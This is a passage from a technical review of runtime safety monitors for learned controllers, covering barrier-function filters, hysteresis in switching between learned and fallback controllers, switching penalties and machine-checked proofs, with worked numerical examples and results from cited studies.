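The calculation of ḣ requires a model of how the machine responds to commands. The barrier function also has to suit the machine. For a car that controls its acceleration, distance to a wall is not enough, because the command affects it only with a delay, as in the rate test described earlier. If d is the distance in metres, v the speed towards the wall, and the brakes can manage 1 m/s², a suitable function is h = 2d − v². It is zero when full braking only just stops the car in time. With α(h) = h, the inequality becomes

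u ≤ −1 + h/(2v),

where u is the acceleration. One metre from the wall and at 1 m/s, h is 1 and the car must brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder. At h = 0, it must brake at the full 1 m/s².

The brakes can only just meet this last demand. If they were worn and could manage only 0.8 m/s², no permitted command would satisfy the inequality, so the optimisation would have no solution. A designer therefore has to prove that the machine has enough control authority, meaning that in every state where h is zero or positive, some permitted command satisfies the inequality. In principle, such a filter does not need a fallback controller, but Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping one in case the optimisation fails.

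Checking only once per control period creates another problem. In the car example, b is −2v, so when the car is at rest, b is zero and the inequality holds for every acceleration. If the car is at rest 4 mm from the wall and the learned controller commands 1 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. The car would move 5 mm in the next tenth of a second, so it hits the wall. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (2024) warns that such states can cause violations, and chattering as the filter turns on and off. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) proposes using several barrier functions together and gives an upper limit on the time between checks.

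### Stalling and oscillating at the boundary

A smooth filter removes the alternation, but it does not make a bad command useful. On the track, the machine covers a fifth of the remaining distance in each step, so ten steps after passing 40 cm it is at 4.3 cm and almost stationary. It gets no more work done than it did with the alternation.

Mestres and colleagues study such stalls for controllers that would reach their target if no obstacle were in the way. A stall can occur only on the boundary, at a point where the correction cancels the machine's motion. Suppose a robot heads straight for its target at a speed in m/s equal to its distance from the target in metres. A round obstacle in its way has a radius of 1 m and is centred 3 m from the target. If the robot reaches the obstacle exactly on the line through the obstacle's centre and the target, its command points straight into the obstacle,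 so the filter removes the whole command and the robot stops.

In this case the stall is unstable. If the robot touches the obstacle 1 cm to one side of the line, a small part of its command points along the edge. The filter does not change that part, so the robot slides a quarter of the way round in under two seconds. Noise would usually free it. But other stalls attract the machine from nearby states. Mestres and colleagues give an example with a more complicated obstacle shape, where this happens whichever stabilising controller the designer chooses.

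Choosing another h for the same safe region, or another α, does not move the stalling points. In two dimensions, a bounded obstacle always produces at least one stalling point. Filtered machines can also circle forever or drift away without limit, although in two dimensions suitable filter settings prevent the circling.

Filters that look ahead can oscillate quickly as well. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, study filters that make the smallest correction that still leaves a safe path. Such a filter minimises only the correction in the next step, so it lets a machine come very close to a limit and then needs a large correction to hold it back. The cycle repeats when the controller approaches the limit again. They also warn that these rapid changes may take a machine outside the conditions for which its model is accurate.

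Their remedy is to minimise the sum of the corrections over several future steps, using a simulation of the controller. They tested it on a small drone whose controller tried to fly 1.5 m to each side, past the 0.75 m limit. The controller was a conventional one, but the filter would treat a neural network the same way. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each.

| Steps considered | Rate of change of the command (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps with a correction |
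|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.59 | – | – |
| 1 | 30.26 | 0.46 | 76 |
| 2 | 23.21 | 0.45 | 81 |
| 5 | 13.69 | 0.42 | 175 |
| 10 | 6.18 | 0.30 | 194 |

Looking ten steps ahead reduced the drone's swings near the limit from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm, but raised the share of steps in which the filter intervened from 15% to 39%. The overall size of the corrections still fell by about a third, so the filter changed the controller's commands more often but by less in total. A reverse-switch margin can similarly make motion smoother while increasing the time spent under the safety system. In simulations of a different machine, looking further ahead increased calculation time by about 60%.

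### Hard and smooth filters on a robot hand

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares hard switching with smooth correction on the same task. A robot hand with 16 joints has to move an object to one position after another without dropping it. Nobody has an exact barrier function for this task, so a neural network estimates how safe the grip will remain after each possible command.

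The hard filter executes the learned controller's command until the network predicts a drop, and then switches to the fallback. The smooth filter considers only commands whose predicted safety is at least a set fraction of the best available, and chooses the one closest to the learned controller's command. The third filter is a separate network that adds a correction to every command. In training, it receives a reward for every step the hand keeps hold of the object, and larger corrections reduce that reward. The table shows simulated results for a rubber duck, with 50 target positions in each of 1,024 runs.

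| Filter | Targets reached | Drops | Average time to first drop (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 |
| Hard switch | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 |
| Smooth, three settings | 82.0–87.4% | 4.8–6.6% | 185–230 |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 |

The hard switch lowered performance by almost 13 percentage points and prevented few drops. All three settings of the smooth filter performed better and prevented more drops. This is good evidence against hard switching for this hand, but the hard filter used a more pessimistic setting of the safety estimate, which may explain part of the gap, and the table covers only one object. Chuang and colleagues also did not measure how often the hard filter switched, so its poor result may have causes other than switching back and forth.

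They then tested the learned correction on a real hand with four objects. When the controller received the object's position from a motion-capture system, the correction reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts, but it also reduced the share of targets reached from 95.2% to 91.5%. The filter offers no guarantee, so it could not replace a proven fallback where a single failure would be catastrophic.

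### Training the learned controller with its filter

On the robot hand, the filter learned to suit a fixed controller. A designer can instead train the controller with the filter already in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which controllers that did not take their filter into account kept proposing unsafe commands and triggering overrides, and so oscillated. The proposed remedy is to pass every command through the filter during training and to use the same filter afterwards.

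The theorem assumes a perfect filter, one that always produces a safe command and never changes a command that is already safe. A command is safe if it keeps the machine in the largest region where some controller could protect it forever. With such a filter, training never causes a violation, and a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered problem. If a controller's expected reward in filtered training is within ε of the best possible, then the controller used with the filter is also within ε of the best safe controller.

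The last result follows from the two conditions. The best safe controller proposes only safe commands, so the filter never changes them, and the controller gets the same reward with or without the filter. No other controller can get more reward with the filter, because the machine then carries out only safe commands, and the best safe controller by definition gets the highest reward possible with safe commands.

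This theorem is the strongest formal argument for returning control at once. A monitor with a margin breaks the second condition because it sometimes replaces a safe command while the machine is close to the boundary. The theorem then does not apply, and even perfect training may end with a controller that earns less reward than the best safe one. However, the theorem requires knowing the largest safe region exactly, and engineers rarely do.

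Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained the filters with reinforcement learning too, because exact calculation is impractical with more than 40 sensor values. One filter simulated the fallback after each proposed command and accepted the command if the car could still stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. A filter that relied only on a learned safety value allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that used no filter. The filtered controllers performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones on both tasks. On the circle task, the controller with the simulating filter performed clearly better and learned faster.

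These experiments measured reward, convergence and violations, but not how often the filter intervened. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) did measure chattering in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They blame undesired behaviour on the separation between controller and filter, and compare several ways of including the filter in training, in simulation and on a real drone. They report that the controller can learn to account for the filter, and that it then performs better.

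The theorem does not guarantee fewer overrides. The reward in filtered training depends only on the command the machine carries out, so an unsafe proposal does not lower the reward if the filter turns it into a good command. The best controller could therefore trigger the filter at every step. Training discourages oscillation only when oscillation lowers the reward, as it does when it keeps a car from making progress towards its goal. A designer who wants fewer overrides for their own sake has to penalize them during training, as Phan and colleagues did with unrecoverable commands.

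## Put a price on switching and let an optimiser decide

Designers chose most of the margins described so far by judgement or experiment, including five steps for the rover and 0.9 for the pendulum. They can instead assign numerical values to their goals, for example a reward for every step under the learned controller and a penalty for every switch, and let an optimisation algorithm find the best rule. The return threshold then follows from those values.

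### Rewards with a penalty for unsafe states

Miller and colleagues treat the monitor's task as a sequence of choices between the learned controller and the fallback. Each step earns a reward, which can be 1 when the learned controller acts and 0 otherwise. With that reward, the total measures utilisation, the share of time the learned controller is in charge. A discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes each step count a little less than the one before, which keeps the total finite. The best switching rule earns the highest total among those that never let the machine reach an unsafe state.

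The counterexamples to common rules mentioned earlier are two machines, each with three states: home, an intermediate state and a crash. The fallback keeps the machine at home if it is already there, but crashes it from the intermediate state. The learned controller moves the machine from home to the intermediate state. In the first machine, the learned controller's next command causes a crash. A monitor that looks one step ahead allows the move to the intermediate state because that state is not itself a crash, but from there neither controller can prevent one. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the path to the crash can always be longer than the monitor's horizon.

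In the second machine, the learned controller returns the system from the intermediate state to the home state and could stay in control forever without a crash. But the recoverable region contains only the home state, so a monitor that keeps the system in this region always selects the fallback, and utilisation is zero instead of 100%.

This gain depends entirely on trusting the learned controller, since one wrong command in the intermediate state would crash the machine. The optimal rule therefore gives up the main attraction of such monitors, a safety case that does not depend on the learned part. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property separation.

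To find the best safe rule, Miller and colleagues build safety into the reward. A step in an unsafe state earns

p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r_max is the highest ordinary reward per step and n is the number of states. Suppose that a rule depends only on the current state and eventually causes a crash. It must do so within n steps, because a machine without randomness that revisits a state repeats the same loop forever. Discounting therefore shrinks the penalty by less than a factor of γⁿ, and what remains exceeds the most that the machine could ever earn, r_max/(1 − γ). Every unsafe rule of this kind has a negative total, while every safe rule earns zero or more. A standard learning algorithm can then search for the highest total without a separate safety constraint.

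The theorem states that if any safe rule exists, one of the best depends only on the machine's current state, so a safe rule that also uses the past or chooses at random does no better. The result also holds for machines that respond randomly if the penalty is larger.

With γ = 0.995 and 10,000 states, the penalty would be about 10²⁴ times the reward for one step. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of a training run. For 400 steps, this gives a penalty of about 1,485, compared with a highest possible total reward of 200. This smaller penalty is large enough only for violations within those 400 steps.

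### Utilisation in simulated vehicles

Miller and colleagues trained neural networks to do the switching in five simulated tasks, in which vehicles follow a leader without getting too close. They used conventional controllers in place of the learned one. The table compares utilisation under these networks with utilisation under a monitor that computes reachable states, averaged over 100 runs with random parameters. Neither monitor allowed a violation in these runs.

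| Task | Trained switch | Reachability monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Turning vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Turning vehicle with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Group of four followers | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The trained switch won three of the five comparisons, one of them by a factor of more than seven. Miller and colleagues conclude that in the other two, training had produced a safe switch but not the best one. A best rule exists by the theorem, but training may not find it.

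In separate tests with the turning vehicle, a simpler monitor that only simulates the unverified controller for a short time reached 65–69% without a violation, against 48–53% for the trained switch. But it allowed violations in two of three versions of the cruise-control task, where the trained switch allowed none. For the group of followers, the trained switch needed about 6 milliseconds per decision, while the reachability monitor needed 876.

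Utilisation may be the wrong thing to reward. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the cruise-control vehicle for staying in a target zone behind the leader, the trained switch used the unverified controller only 5.6% of the time. Even so, the vehicle followed slightly more closely, at an average distance of 11.6 instead of 12.3.

### Hysteresis without a price

By the theorem, a monitor with hysteresis cannot achieve a higher reward than the best rule based on the machine's state alone if the reward depends only on the state and the chosen controller. On the straight track, for example, the margin did not raise utilisation, and the learned controller's steps came earlier with the single threshold, which slightly increases the discounted reward.

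The theorem assumes that the monitor has access to the full state. With noisy sensors, or controllers that have internal memory, the past contains information that the latest reading does not, so hysteresis could still help even if switching carried no penalty.

Memory can also help when the machine has to do more than stay safe. Suppose it must visit a service point at least once, and the visit slightly reduces its reward. Because of discounting, a later visit always reduces the total reward less than an earlier one, but never visiting breaks the requirement, so no rule is the best. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, prove that rules with limited memory can still come as close as desired to the highest possible reward. Here, the monitor could count 1,000 steps and then make the visit. A rule without memory can come as close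 only by choosing at random.

### Two thresholds once switches have a price

If every switch carries a penalty, the reward in each step depends on which controller acted in the previous step, so the current mode becomes part of the state. *Optimal Switching On and Off the Entire Service Capacity* (2013) models a queue whose servers have start-up and shut-down costs. Its state consists of the number of customers and whether the servers are on.

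Miller and colleagues' theorem still applies to this larger state if the designer adds a constant to every step's reward so that no reward is negative. But because the state includes the mode, the best rule can now have hysteresis.

Let D(x) be how much more the machine's future is worth at state x with the learned controller in charge than with the fallback. Returning to the learned controller is worthwhile only if D(x) exceeds the penalty for the reverse switch. Leaving it for the fallback is worthwhile only if −D(x) exceeds the penalty for the forward switch. Between these two thresholds, the current controller should stay in charge.

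Economists know this pattern from firms that enter and leave a market. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm whose product's price changes randomly. Suppose each unit costs 10 to produce, entering the market costs 20 per unit of output, leaving costs 10, and the interest rate is 5%. A simple calculation adds interest on the entry cost to the production cost, giving an entry price of 11, and subtracts interest on the exit cost, giving an exit price of 9.5. Dixit shows that the best entry price is above 11 and the best exit price is below 9.5. The firm gains by waiting because the price may soon reverse, which would waste the money spent on switching.

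Dixit's numerical solutions show considerable hysteresis even with small costs, and *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) derives formulas that help explain why. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that, for a broad class of random processes, the gap tends to widen as the costs rise. The effect of greater volatility on the gap depends on the process.

### How the gap grows with the price

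A controller moves the machine whose state it reads, whereas a small firm doesn't influence the market price. Dalang and Vinckenbosch (2012), in *Optimal expulsion and optimal confinement of a Brownian particle*, solve a problem closer to the monitor's. A player tries to keep a randomly moving particle inside an interval for as long as possible by pushing it left or right at a constant speed. Each change of direction subtracts a fixed penalty from the time the particle stays inside.

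If switches are free, the best strategy always pushes towards the middle, so it has a single threshold and switches extremely often. With a price c, the player should let the particle pass the middle by some distance before changing direction. Let G be the gap between the two thresholds, v the speed of the push and σ² the variance that the disturbances add per second. Rearranging Dalang and Vinckenbosch's equation for the thresholds gives

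z − tanh(z) = v²c/σ², where z = vG/σ².

For small prices, G is approximately the cube root of 3σ⁴c/v. The table assumes an interval one metre long, a push of 5 cm per second and disturbances with a standard deviation of 10 cm after one second.

| Price of a switch (s) | Best gap (cm) | Average time between switches (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 20.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 8.9 |

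Raising the price from 0.01 seconds to 1 second makes the gap only about five times as wide. Because of the cube root, even a tiny price justifies a noticeable gap, and misjudging the price by a factor of two changes a small gap by only about a quarter. If the price is above 9.6 seconds, switching is never worthwhile.

In *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, Xia and Yao (2026) find similar results for a state that drifts towards a higher or lower level, depending on the mode. Their example is advertising, where an expensive campaign builds more goodwill. Depending on the costs, the best policy has two thresholds, switches in only one direction, or stays in one mode after at most one switch at the start. A permanent latch can therefore be the best rule when switching back would cost more than it gains.

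A price on switching determines the gap only if a wider gap also has a disadvantage. On the straight track, a wider margin does not reduce utilisation, so an optimiser that ignored discounting and penalised only switches would choose the widest margin possible. In Dalang and Vinckenbosch's problem, the disadvantage is that a wide gap lets the particle get closer to the edges.

### Why the forward switch should be free

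The particle example also shows a problem with penalising switches in both directions. With a five-second penalty, the best strategy leaves the push unchanged if the particle starts within 3.4 cm of an edge and is being pushed towards it. The particle will probably leave the interval before a reversal could help, so reversing the push is not worth the penalty. A safety monitor that followed this strategy would fail to intervene when the danger was greatest.

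In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) penalise the forward switch because a false alarm would end the mission needlessly. Their fallback for a six-rotor drone turns off the motors and opens a parachute. The reward is −1 for leaving the permitted area and −α for opening the parachute. If the parachute always keeps the drone inside the area, and one ignores discounting, opening it gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of leaving without it exceeds α. With α = 0.05, the optimal policy would keep the parachute closed at any risk below 5%.

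### Tree search for the return

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) penalises only the reverse switch. The system drives a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The learned controller is a neural network that steers from camera images, and the fallback is the simulator's autopilot. The monitor re-evaluates which controller to use when conditions change, such as the road type, the weather, the traffic or the state of a camera.

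For the forward switch, the monitor compares one number for each controller:

α₁ × speed score − α₂ × collision likelihood.

Another neural network estimates both terms from 111,800 earlier simulations with each controller. It does this quickly, which matters because the learned controller is still driving. The monitor switches to the fallback if the fallback's number is higher.

For the reverse switch, the monitor has more time and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and examines the promising ones more often. Each future covers the next three stretches of road and includes random changes in weather, traffic and camera faults. At each simulated event, the monitor can keep the current controller or switch. After 500 simulations, it makes the choice that seems best over all three stretches.

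The reward for the reverse switch also subtracts α₃ times a switching penalty. The penalty is zero until the second switch, and from then on it is the number of switches so far divided by the maximum possible in the planned future. If ten are possible, the penalty after four switches is 0.4. Luo and colleagues set α₁ and α₂ to 1 and α₃ to 0.5, so this penalty lowers the reward by 0.2, as much as an extra 20 percentage points of collision likelihood would.

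Two more rules are set by hand. The car may not return to the learned controller at intersections, in roundabouts or during lane changes. Each controller must also run for a while with its output unused before it takes over, as in Sha and colleagues' upgrade procedure.

### Results in the driving simulator

Luo and colleagues compared five set-ups on four tracks, with 30 runs per track. One of them, the greedy two-way monitor, uses the one-step comparison in both directions and has no switching penalty. The table shows how many of the 120 runs the car failed to complete.

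| Set-up | No camera faults | Permanent fault | Temporary faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller only | 32 | 72 | 34 |
| Fallback only | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One-way Simplex | 31 | 31 | 30 |
| Greedy two-way monitor | 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Dynamic Simplex | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The difference between the last two set-ups is too small to mean much without faults, but the large difference with faults is good evidence that planning ahead helped in this simulator. Dynamic Simplex also had a median safety score of 1, the best possible value, on every track. This score combines the distance completed with whether the car hit anything, though a median can hide rare collisions.

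The fallback was much slower than Dynamic Simplex. On the three tracks it could complete, its median times without faults were 253, 607 and 186 seconds, compared with 152, 362 and 106. The greedy monitor was faster than Dynamic Simplex on two of the four tracks and slower on the other two.

Without faults, Dynamic Simplex returned control to the network 1.9 times per run on average, compared with 3.3 for the greedy monitor. With temporary faults, Dynamic Simplex returned control more often than the greedy monitor on every track, averaging 3.5 times per run compared with 3.0. This may be partly because some of the greedy monitor's runs ended early in failure, which left less time for switching.

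The travel times need some caution because those for the fourth track appear to contain a copying error. The paper gives the same five median times, to the hundredth of a second, for runs with no faults, permanent faults and temporary faults, although the numbers of failures and switches differ.

Luo and colleagues also varied the weights. Raising α₃ from 0 to 1 gradually reduced the number of switches. With α₁ = 1 and no switching penalty, the car was fastest but had more failures or collisions. In these tests, the penalty worked as intended, but the main comparison changes both the planning and the penalty, so it cannot separate their effects.

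More simulation also reduced switching, from 6.3 switches per run with 100 simulated futures per decision to 3.3 with 2,000. Travel time showed no such trend, at 235 seconds with 100 futures, 197 with 500, 232 with 1,000 and 231 with 2,000. The advantage of the chosen setting, 500, may therefore be partly due to chance. A decision took 0.94 seconds on average at that setting.

### Weights, models and the missing guarantee

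The weights in Dynamic Simplex are as arbitrary as a hand-set margin, because Luo and colleagues tuned them by hand, choosing the combination with the best travel times and safety scores. A switching penalty is easier to justify when it represents something measurable, such as wear on a valve or seconds lost in a changeover. The designer could then recalculate the gap for a new machine instead of repeating the experiments.

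The optimiser also depends on its model. Luo and colleagues trained the prediction network in the same simulator they used for testing, on the same 50 road segments that made up the test tracks. They point out that tree search eventually finds the best choice for the model. A real road may differ from that model, however. The hand-written rules still mattered, because Dynamic Simplex failed 4 of 30 runs on the freeway track without them and none with them.

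Dynamic Simplex had no safety guarantee in these tests. Its fallback failed all 30 runs on the second track, so it was not a verified controller in the Simplex sense. The forward switch also trades safety for speed. If the learned controller's speed score is 0.3 higher than the fallback's and its collision likelihood is 0.2 higher, the formula leaves it in control. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their data-driven approach cannot be verified, and they expect real applications to add verified conditions for the forward switch.

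Miller and colleagues' trained switches are also neural networks. The theorem covers a machine with finitely many states, but the tests used simulated vehicles with continuous positions and speeds. After each round of training, the team tested the network in simulation and kept the best one that had caused no violations. These tests are useful evidence, but they don't prove that the switch is safe from every starting state.

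Lazarus and colleagues argue that deep networks are unsuitable for the switch because they are hard to verify, so they restrict it to a weighted sum of a few quantities, including the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance to the edge of the permitted area. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) optimises only a single threshold in a short program. The program replaces the network's command when that command differs too much from a simple controller's, and the optimiser chooses the threshold to avoid both violations and unnecessary interventions. A designer could tune separate thresholds for switching away from the network and back to it in the same way, and engineers could still read and check the result.

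Other designs get their guarantees from the fallback. In *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025) use the learned controller's estimate of future reward to decide when the fallback takes over. They prove that the combination reaches its goal as reliably as the fallback does. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) considers machines whose dynamics change between several modes. At each change, its algorithm uses a learned controller only if a calculation certifies it as safe, and otherwise uses a fallback known to be stable. The algorithm also calculates how long the machine must stay in each mode.

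A designer can also keep the proved forward-switch condition as a fixed rule and let the optimiser decide only when to return, among the states where that condition does not hold. Oh and colleagues similarly use a filter rather than a penalty to enforce safety during training. On the second three-state machine, utilisation would remain at zero because the forward-switch condition excludes the intermediate state, but engineers could replace the learned controller or change the price of a switch without repeating the safety proof.

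## Whether the return rule can affect safety

If a fixed forward-switch condition keeps the machine safe on its own, designers can choose the return rule for performance alone. Phan and colleagues write that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, and Damare and colleagues give the same reason for designing theirs heuristically. This is true as long as the monitor tests every command from the learned controller before the machine executes it. But the switching logic in both papers does not test the first command after the return, so safety at that step depends on the return rule.

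### Why the previous controller should not matter

The safety proof is the induction described earlier. The machine starts in the recoverable region, and if it is there at one check, it is still there at the next, because either the fallback acted or the learned controller's command passed the forward test. The proof doesn't depend on which controller acted before or why control switched. A monitor that returned control at random would be just as safe, provided it still tested the learned controller's command. Rapid switching could make the machine oscillate, but only within the recoverable region.

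Yang and colleagues proved this for a monitor that tests every learned command and has no rule for returning control. Damare and colleagues base their safety theorem on that proof, but their monitor does return control, which adds a step that the original proof did not have to cover.

### The first command after the return

In the published logic, the monitor applies the forward test only if the learned controller is in charge. If the fallback is in charge, the monitor checks only the return condition. When that condition holds, the machine executes the learned controller's command without a forward test, and the monitor runs the next test one period later.

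The proof therefore needs the further assumption that whenever the return condition holds, the forward-switch condition is false for the command the machine is about to execute. Phan and colleagues state this requirement and require it for every possible command. Their claim that the return rule does not affect safety is correct for return rules that meet this requirement.

Their simulation rule does the necessary check, because its first simulated step uses the network's command in the current state. However, their framework also allows networks that choose commands at random, which may issue a different command from the one simulated. For these networks, the monitor has to draw the command once and use it in both the simulation and the real system. Their distance rule also meets the requirement, once the printed supremum is corrected to an infimum.

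The m-step barrier rule of Damare and colleagues meets only half of the requirement. Their forward-switch condition has one part for the operating limits and one for the barrier function h, and the return rule excludes only the first. It tightens the operating limits by the most the system can move in m periods, which is more than the forward test tightens them. For h, the forward test uses a prediction based on the command that the learned controller proposes, but the return rule uses only how fast h is currently changing under the fallback. The return rule can therefore hold at the same time as the forward-switch condition.

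The car from the discussion of safety filters shows what can go wrong. Its barrier function is h = 2d − v², where d is the distance to a wall and v is the speed towards it, and its brakes can slow it at up to 1 m/s². A fallback that brakes fully keeps h constant, so the barrier part of the return rule holds for any m. Suppose the control period is 0.1 seconds, the speed limit is 3 m/s and m is 4. The rest of the return rule then requires a distance above 1.2 metres and a speed below 2.6 m/s. The learned controller always accelerates towards the wall at 1 m/s².

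| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | h | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.460 | 2.0 | 0.92 | The command passes the forward test, and the learned controller acts |
| 0.1 | 2.255 | 2.1 | 0.10 | The command fails the test, and the fallback brakes |
| 0.2 | 2.050 | 2.0 | 0.10 | The return condition holds, and the learned controller acts untested |
| 0.3 | 1.845 | 2.1 | −0.72 | The command fails the test, and the fallback brakes too late |

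At the end, the car needs 2.2 metres to stop and has only 1.85 metres left, so it hits the wall at about 0.85 m/s. A forward test at 0.2 seconds would have predicted h = −0.72 and kept the fallback controller active.

The formal definition in Damare and colleagues' paper requires slightly more of a barrier function than this one provides, since the fallback must also push h back up from negative values. The gap exists under that definition too. A robot might be standing 5 cm from a pillar in the middle of a large room, with a fallback that keeps it still. Its h is positive and constant, and the walls are far away, so the return condition holds. If the learned controller's first command moves the robot 8 cm towards the pillar, the robot hits it.

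This is an analysis of the logic published in 2022, and nothing went wrong in the experiments. Damare and colleagues attacked their network from 19 starting states. Each attack led to a forward switch and later a return, and the power network always stayed within its limits. One untested step would also rarely matter in that power network. When a dummy controller drove the voltage towards its limit, the voltage rose by about 0.8 volts per step at the end, and the permitted range extends 14.4 volts either side of the target. A fast machine with a long control period has less room for error.

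An extended version, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022, last revised in November 2024), lists its new contributions, which cover systems with several modes, approximate models and new experiments. The list does not mention the return rule.

### The repair

The fix is to return control only if the return condition holds and the forward-switch condition is false for the learned controller's current proposed command. The monitor already evaluates the forward-switch condition in every period under the learned controller, so the extra test needs no new mathematics and little computing time. With this test, the induction covers every return rule, and designers can choose m for performance alone.

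Several of the other designs include such a test. The timer rule for the delivery robot checks the state that the learned controller's command would lead to, and the black-box design tests a complete plan before it executes any learned command. SOTER and the rover's distance rule return control to the learned controller only where no command could do harm within the next period. For groups of robots, Mehmood and colleagues use a forward-switch condition that does not depend on the proposed command. Their return threshold is m times the forward threshold, so the forward-switch condition is always false when control returns to the learned controller.

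### NASA's machine-checked proofs

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center have proved the safety of such monitors in PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues describe the monitor as a loop. If a condition M holds, the learned controller may run, and the monitor checks M again at least once every τ seconds. If M does not hold, the fallback runs. M is therefore the opposite of a forward-switch condition.

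To use the result, a designer chooses a takeover condition G and proves three things about the machine:

1. At the start, the machine is safe, and M or G holds.
2. A monitored run of the learned controller from a safe state stays safe, and ends with M or G holding.
3. From any state where G holds, the fallback keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

PVS then guarantees the safety of the whole system, whatever is inside the learned controller. The paper doesn't specify when the fallback should stop, but the loop always tests M before the learned controller starts, so the controller never takes an untested first step.

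*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, covers drones and other uncrewed aircraft and makes the return explicit. While the fallback runs, the monitor checks a second condition, N, which holds as long as the fallback is still needed. The designer has to prove a fourth statement, that M holds whenever N does not. Phan and colleagues have the same requirement in different notation. Safety would follow from the first three statements alone, because the loop tests M anyway. The fourth ensures that the learned controller is allowed to start when the fallback is no longer needed.

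In one of the paper's examples, which has no hysteresis, an aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The learned controller may fly it within an inner circle. In the ring around that circle, the fallback turns the aircraft and flies it towards the centre. The learned controller may resume as soon as a check shows that the aircraft is back in the inner circle. The proof holds under this rule even though the aircraft could alternate between controllers at the circle's edge. Safety depends on the width of the ring, which must be at least the distance flown between two checks plus the diameter of a turn. At 20 m/s, with a check every half second and a turning radius of 40 metres, that is 10 + 80 = 90 metres.

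In another example, a drone meets an oncoming aircraft, and the fallback moves the drone sideways. The fallback takes over while the other aircraft is still far ahead, and the learned controller may return only once that aircraft is a set distance behind. The two aircraft keep moving apart after they pass, so no deliberate margin is needed to prevent rapid switching.

The NASA team also proved a rule about regaining M, but it is much weaker than the safety rule. It states that some run of the system reaches a state where M holds, so the learned controller can get control back. It doesn't guarantee this, because other runs may never reach such a state, and the monitor could miss a brief moment when M holds between two checks.

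### Checks at intervals

The induction assumes that the forward test covers at least the time until the next check. If it doesn't, a wider return margin cannot compensate. For monitors that check only periodically, Wintz and Sanfelice suggest placing the return thresholds far enough inside the safe set that the machine cannot leave it within one sampling interval. They write that a machine that starts where a return is allowed will then never leave the safe set.

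This protects only the first interval after the return. Suppose the learned controller moves a machine towards the boundary at 1 m/s, and the monitor checks once a second. The monitor switches to the fallback at 0.5 metres from the boundary and back to the learned controller at 3 metres. The machine cannot cover 3 metres in a second, so the thresholds follow the suggestion. If the machine starts at 3.6 metres, it is at 2.6, 1.6 and 0.6 metres at the next three checks. At 0.6 metres the learned controller is still allowed to act, and one second later the machine is 0.4 metres past the boundary. With a return threshold of 30 metres and a start at 30.6, the machine still crosses the boundary, but 27 seconds later. A forward threshold of 1 metre prevents the crossing in both cases.

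The NASA team reports that the proofs themselves revealed limits on the time between checks. In the first example of the paper on uncrewed aircraft, a drone follows another and must stay more than a distance D behind it. Let V be the largest possible difference between their speeds, and A the follower's braking rate. In the worst case, the follower closes in at speed V for the whole interval τ before the monitor notices, and then brakes. The forward switch must therefore happen at a gap of at least

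D + V·τ + V²/(2A).

The condition printed in the paper simplifies to D + V²/(2A) − A·τ²/2, which allows a smaller gap when the checks are further apart. With V = 10 m/s, A = 2 m/s² and τ = 1 second, it requires 24 metres beyond D, but the follower needs 35. This is probably a misprint, since PVS should not accept a proof of a false statement. For engineers who want to reuse the result, the published PVS files are a better source because they contain the formulas that PVS checked.

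Yang and colleagues also assume that the learned controller's command stays the same between checks. If the controller can change it, as SOTER's drone does up to 15 times per monitor period, the forward test must allow for every command the controller could issue in that time. A return margin does not help here either, because the problem recurs each time the machine approaches the boundary.

### Delayed commands

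The effect of a delay depends on where it occurs. In Damare and colleagues' experiments, the neural network ran on a computer outside the simulator. A round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the 3.2-millisecond control period, so every command arrived one period late. An outdated command may be a bad one, but the delay does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the monitor tests each command against the current state when it arrives.

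A late command does matter for the simulation rule, which assumes that the network responds immediately to each simulated state. After the return, the machine would first execute a command that the network computed for the previous state, and the simulation would not have tested that command. The repair solves this problem if the monitor tests the actual command.

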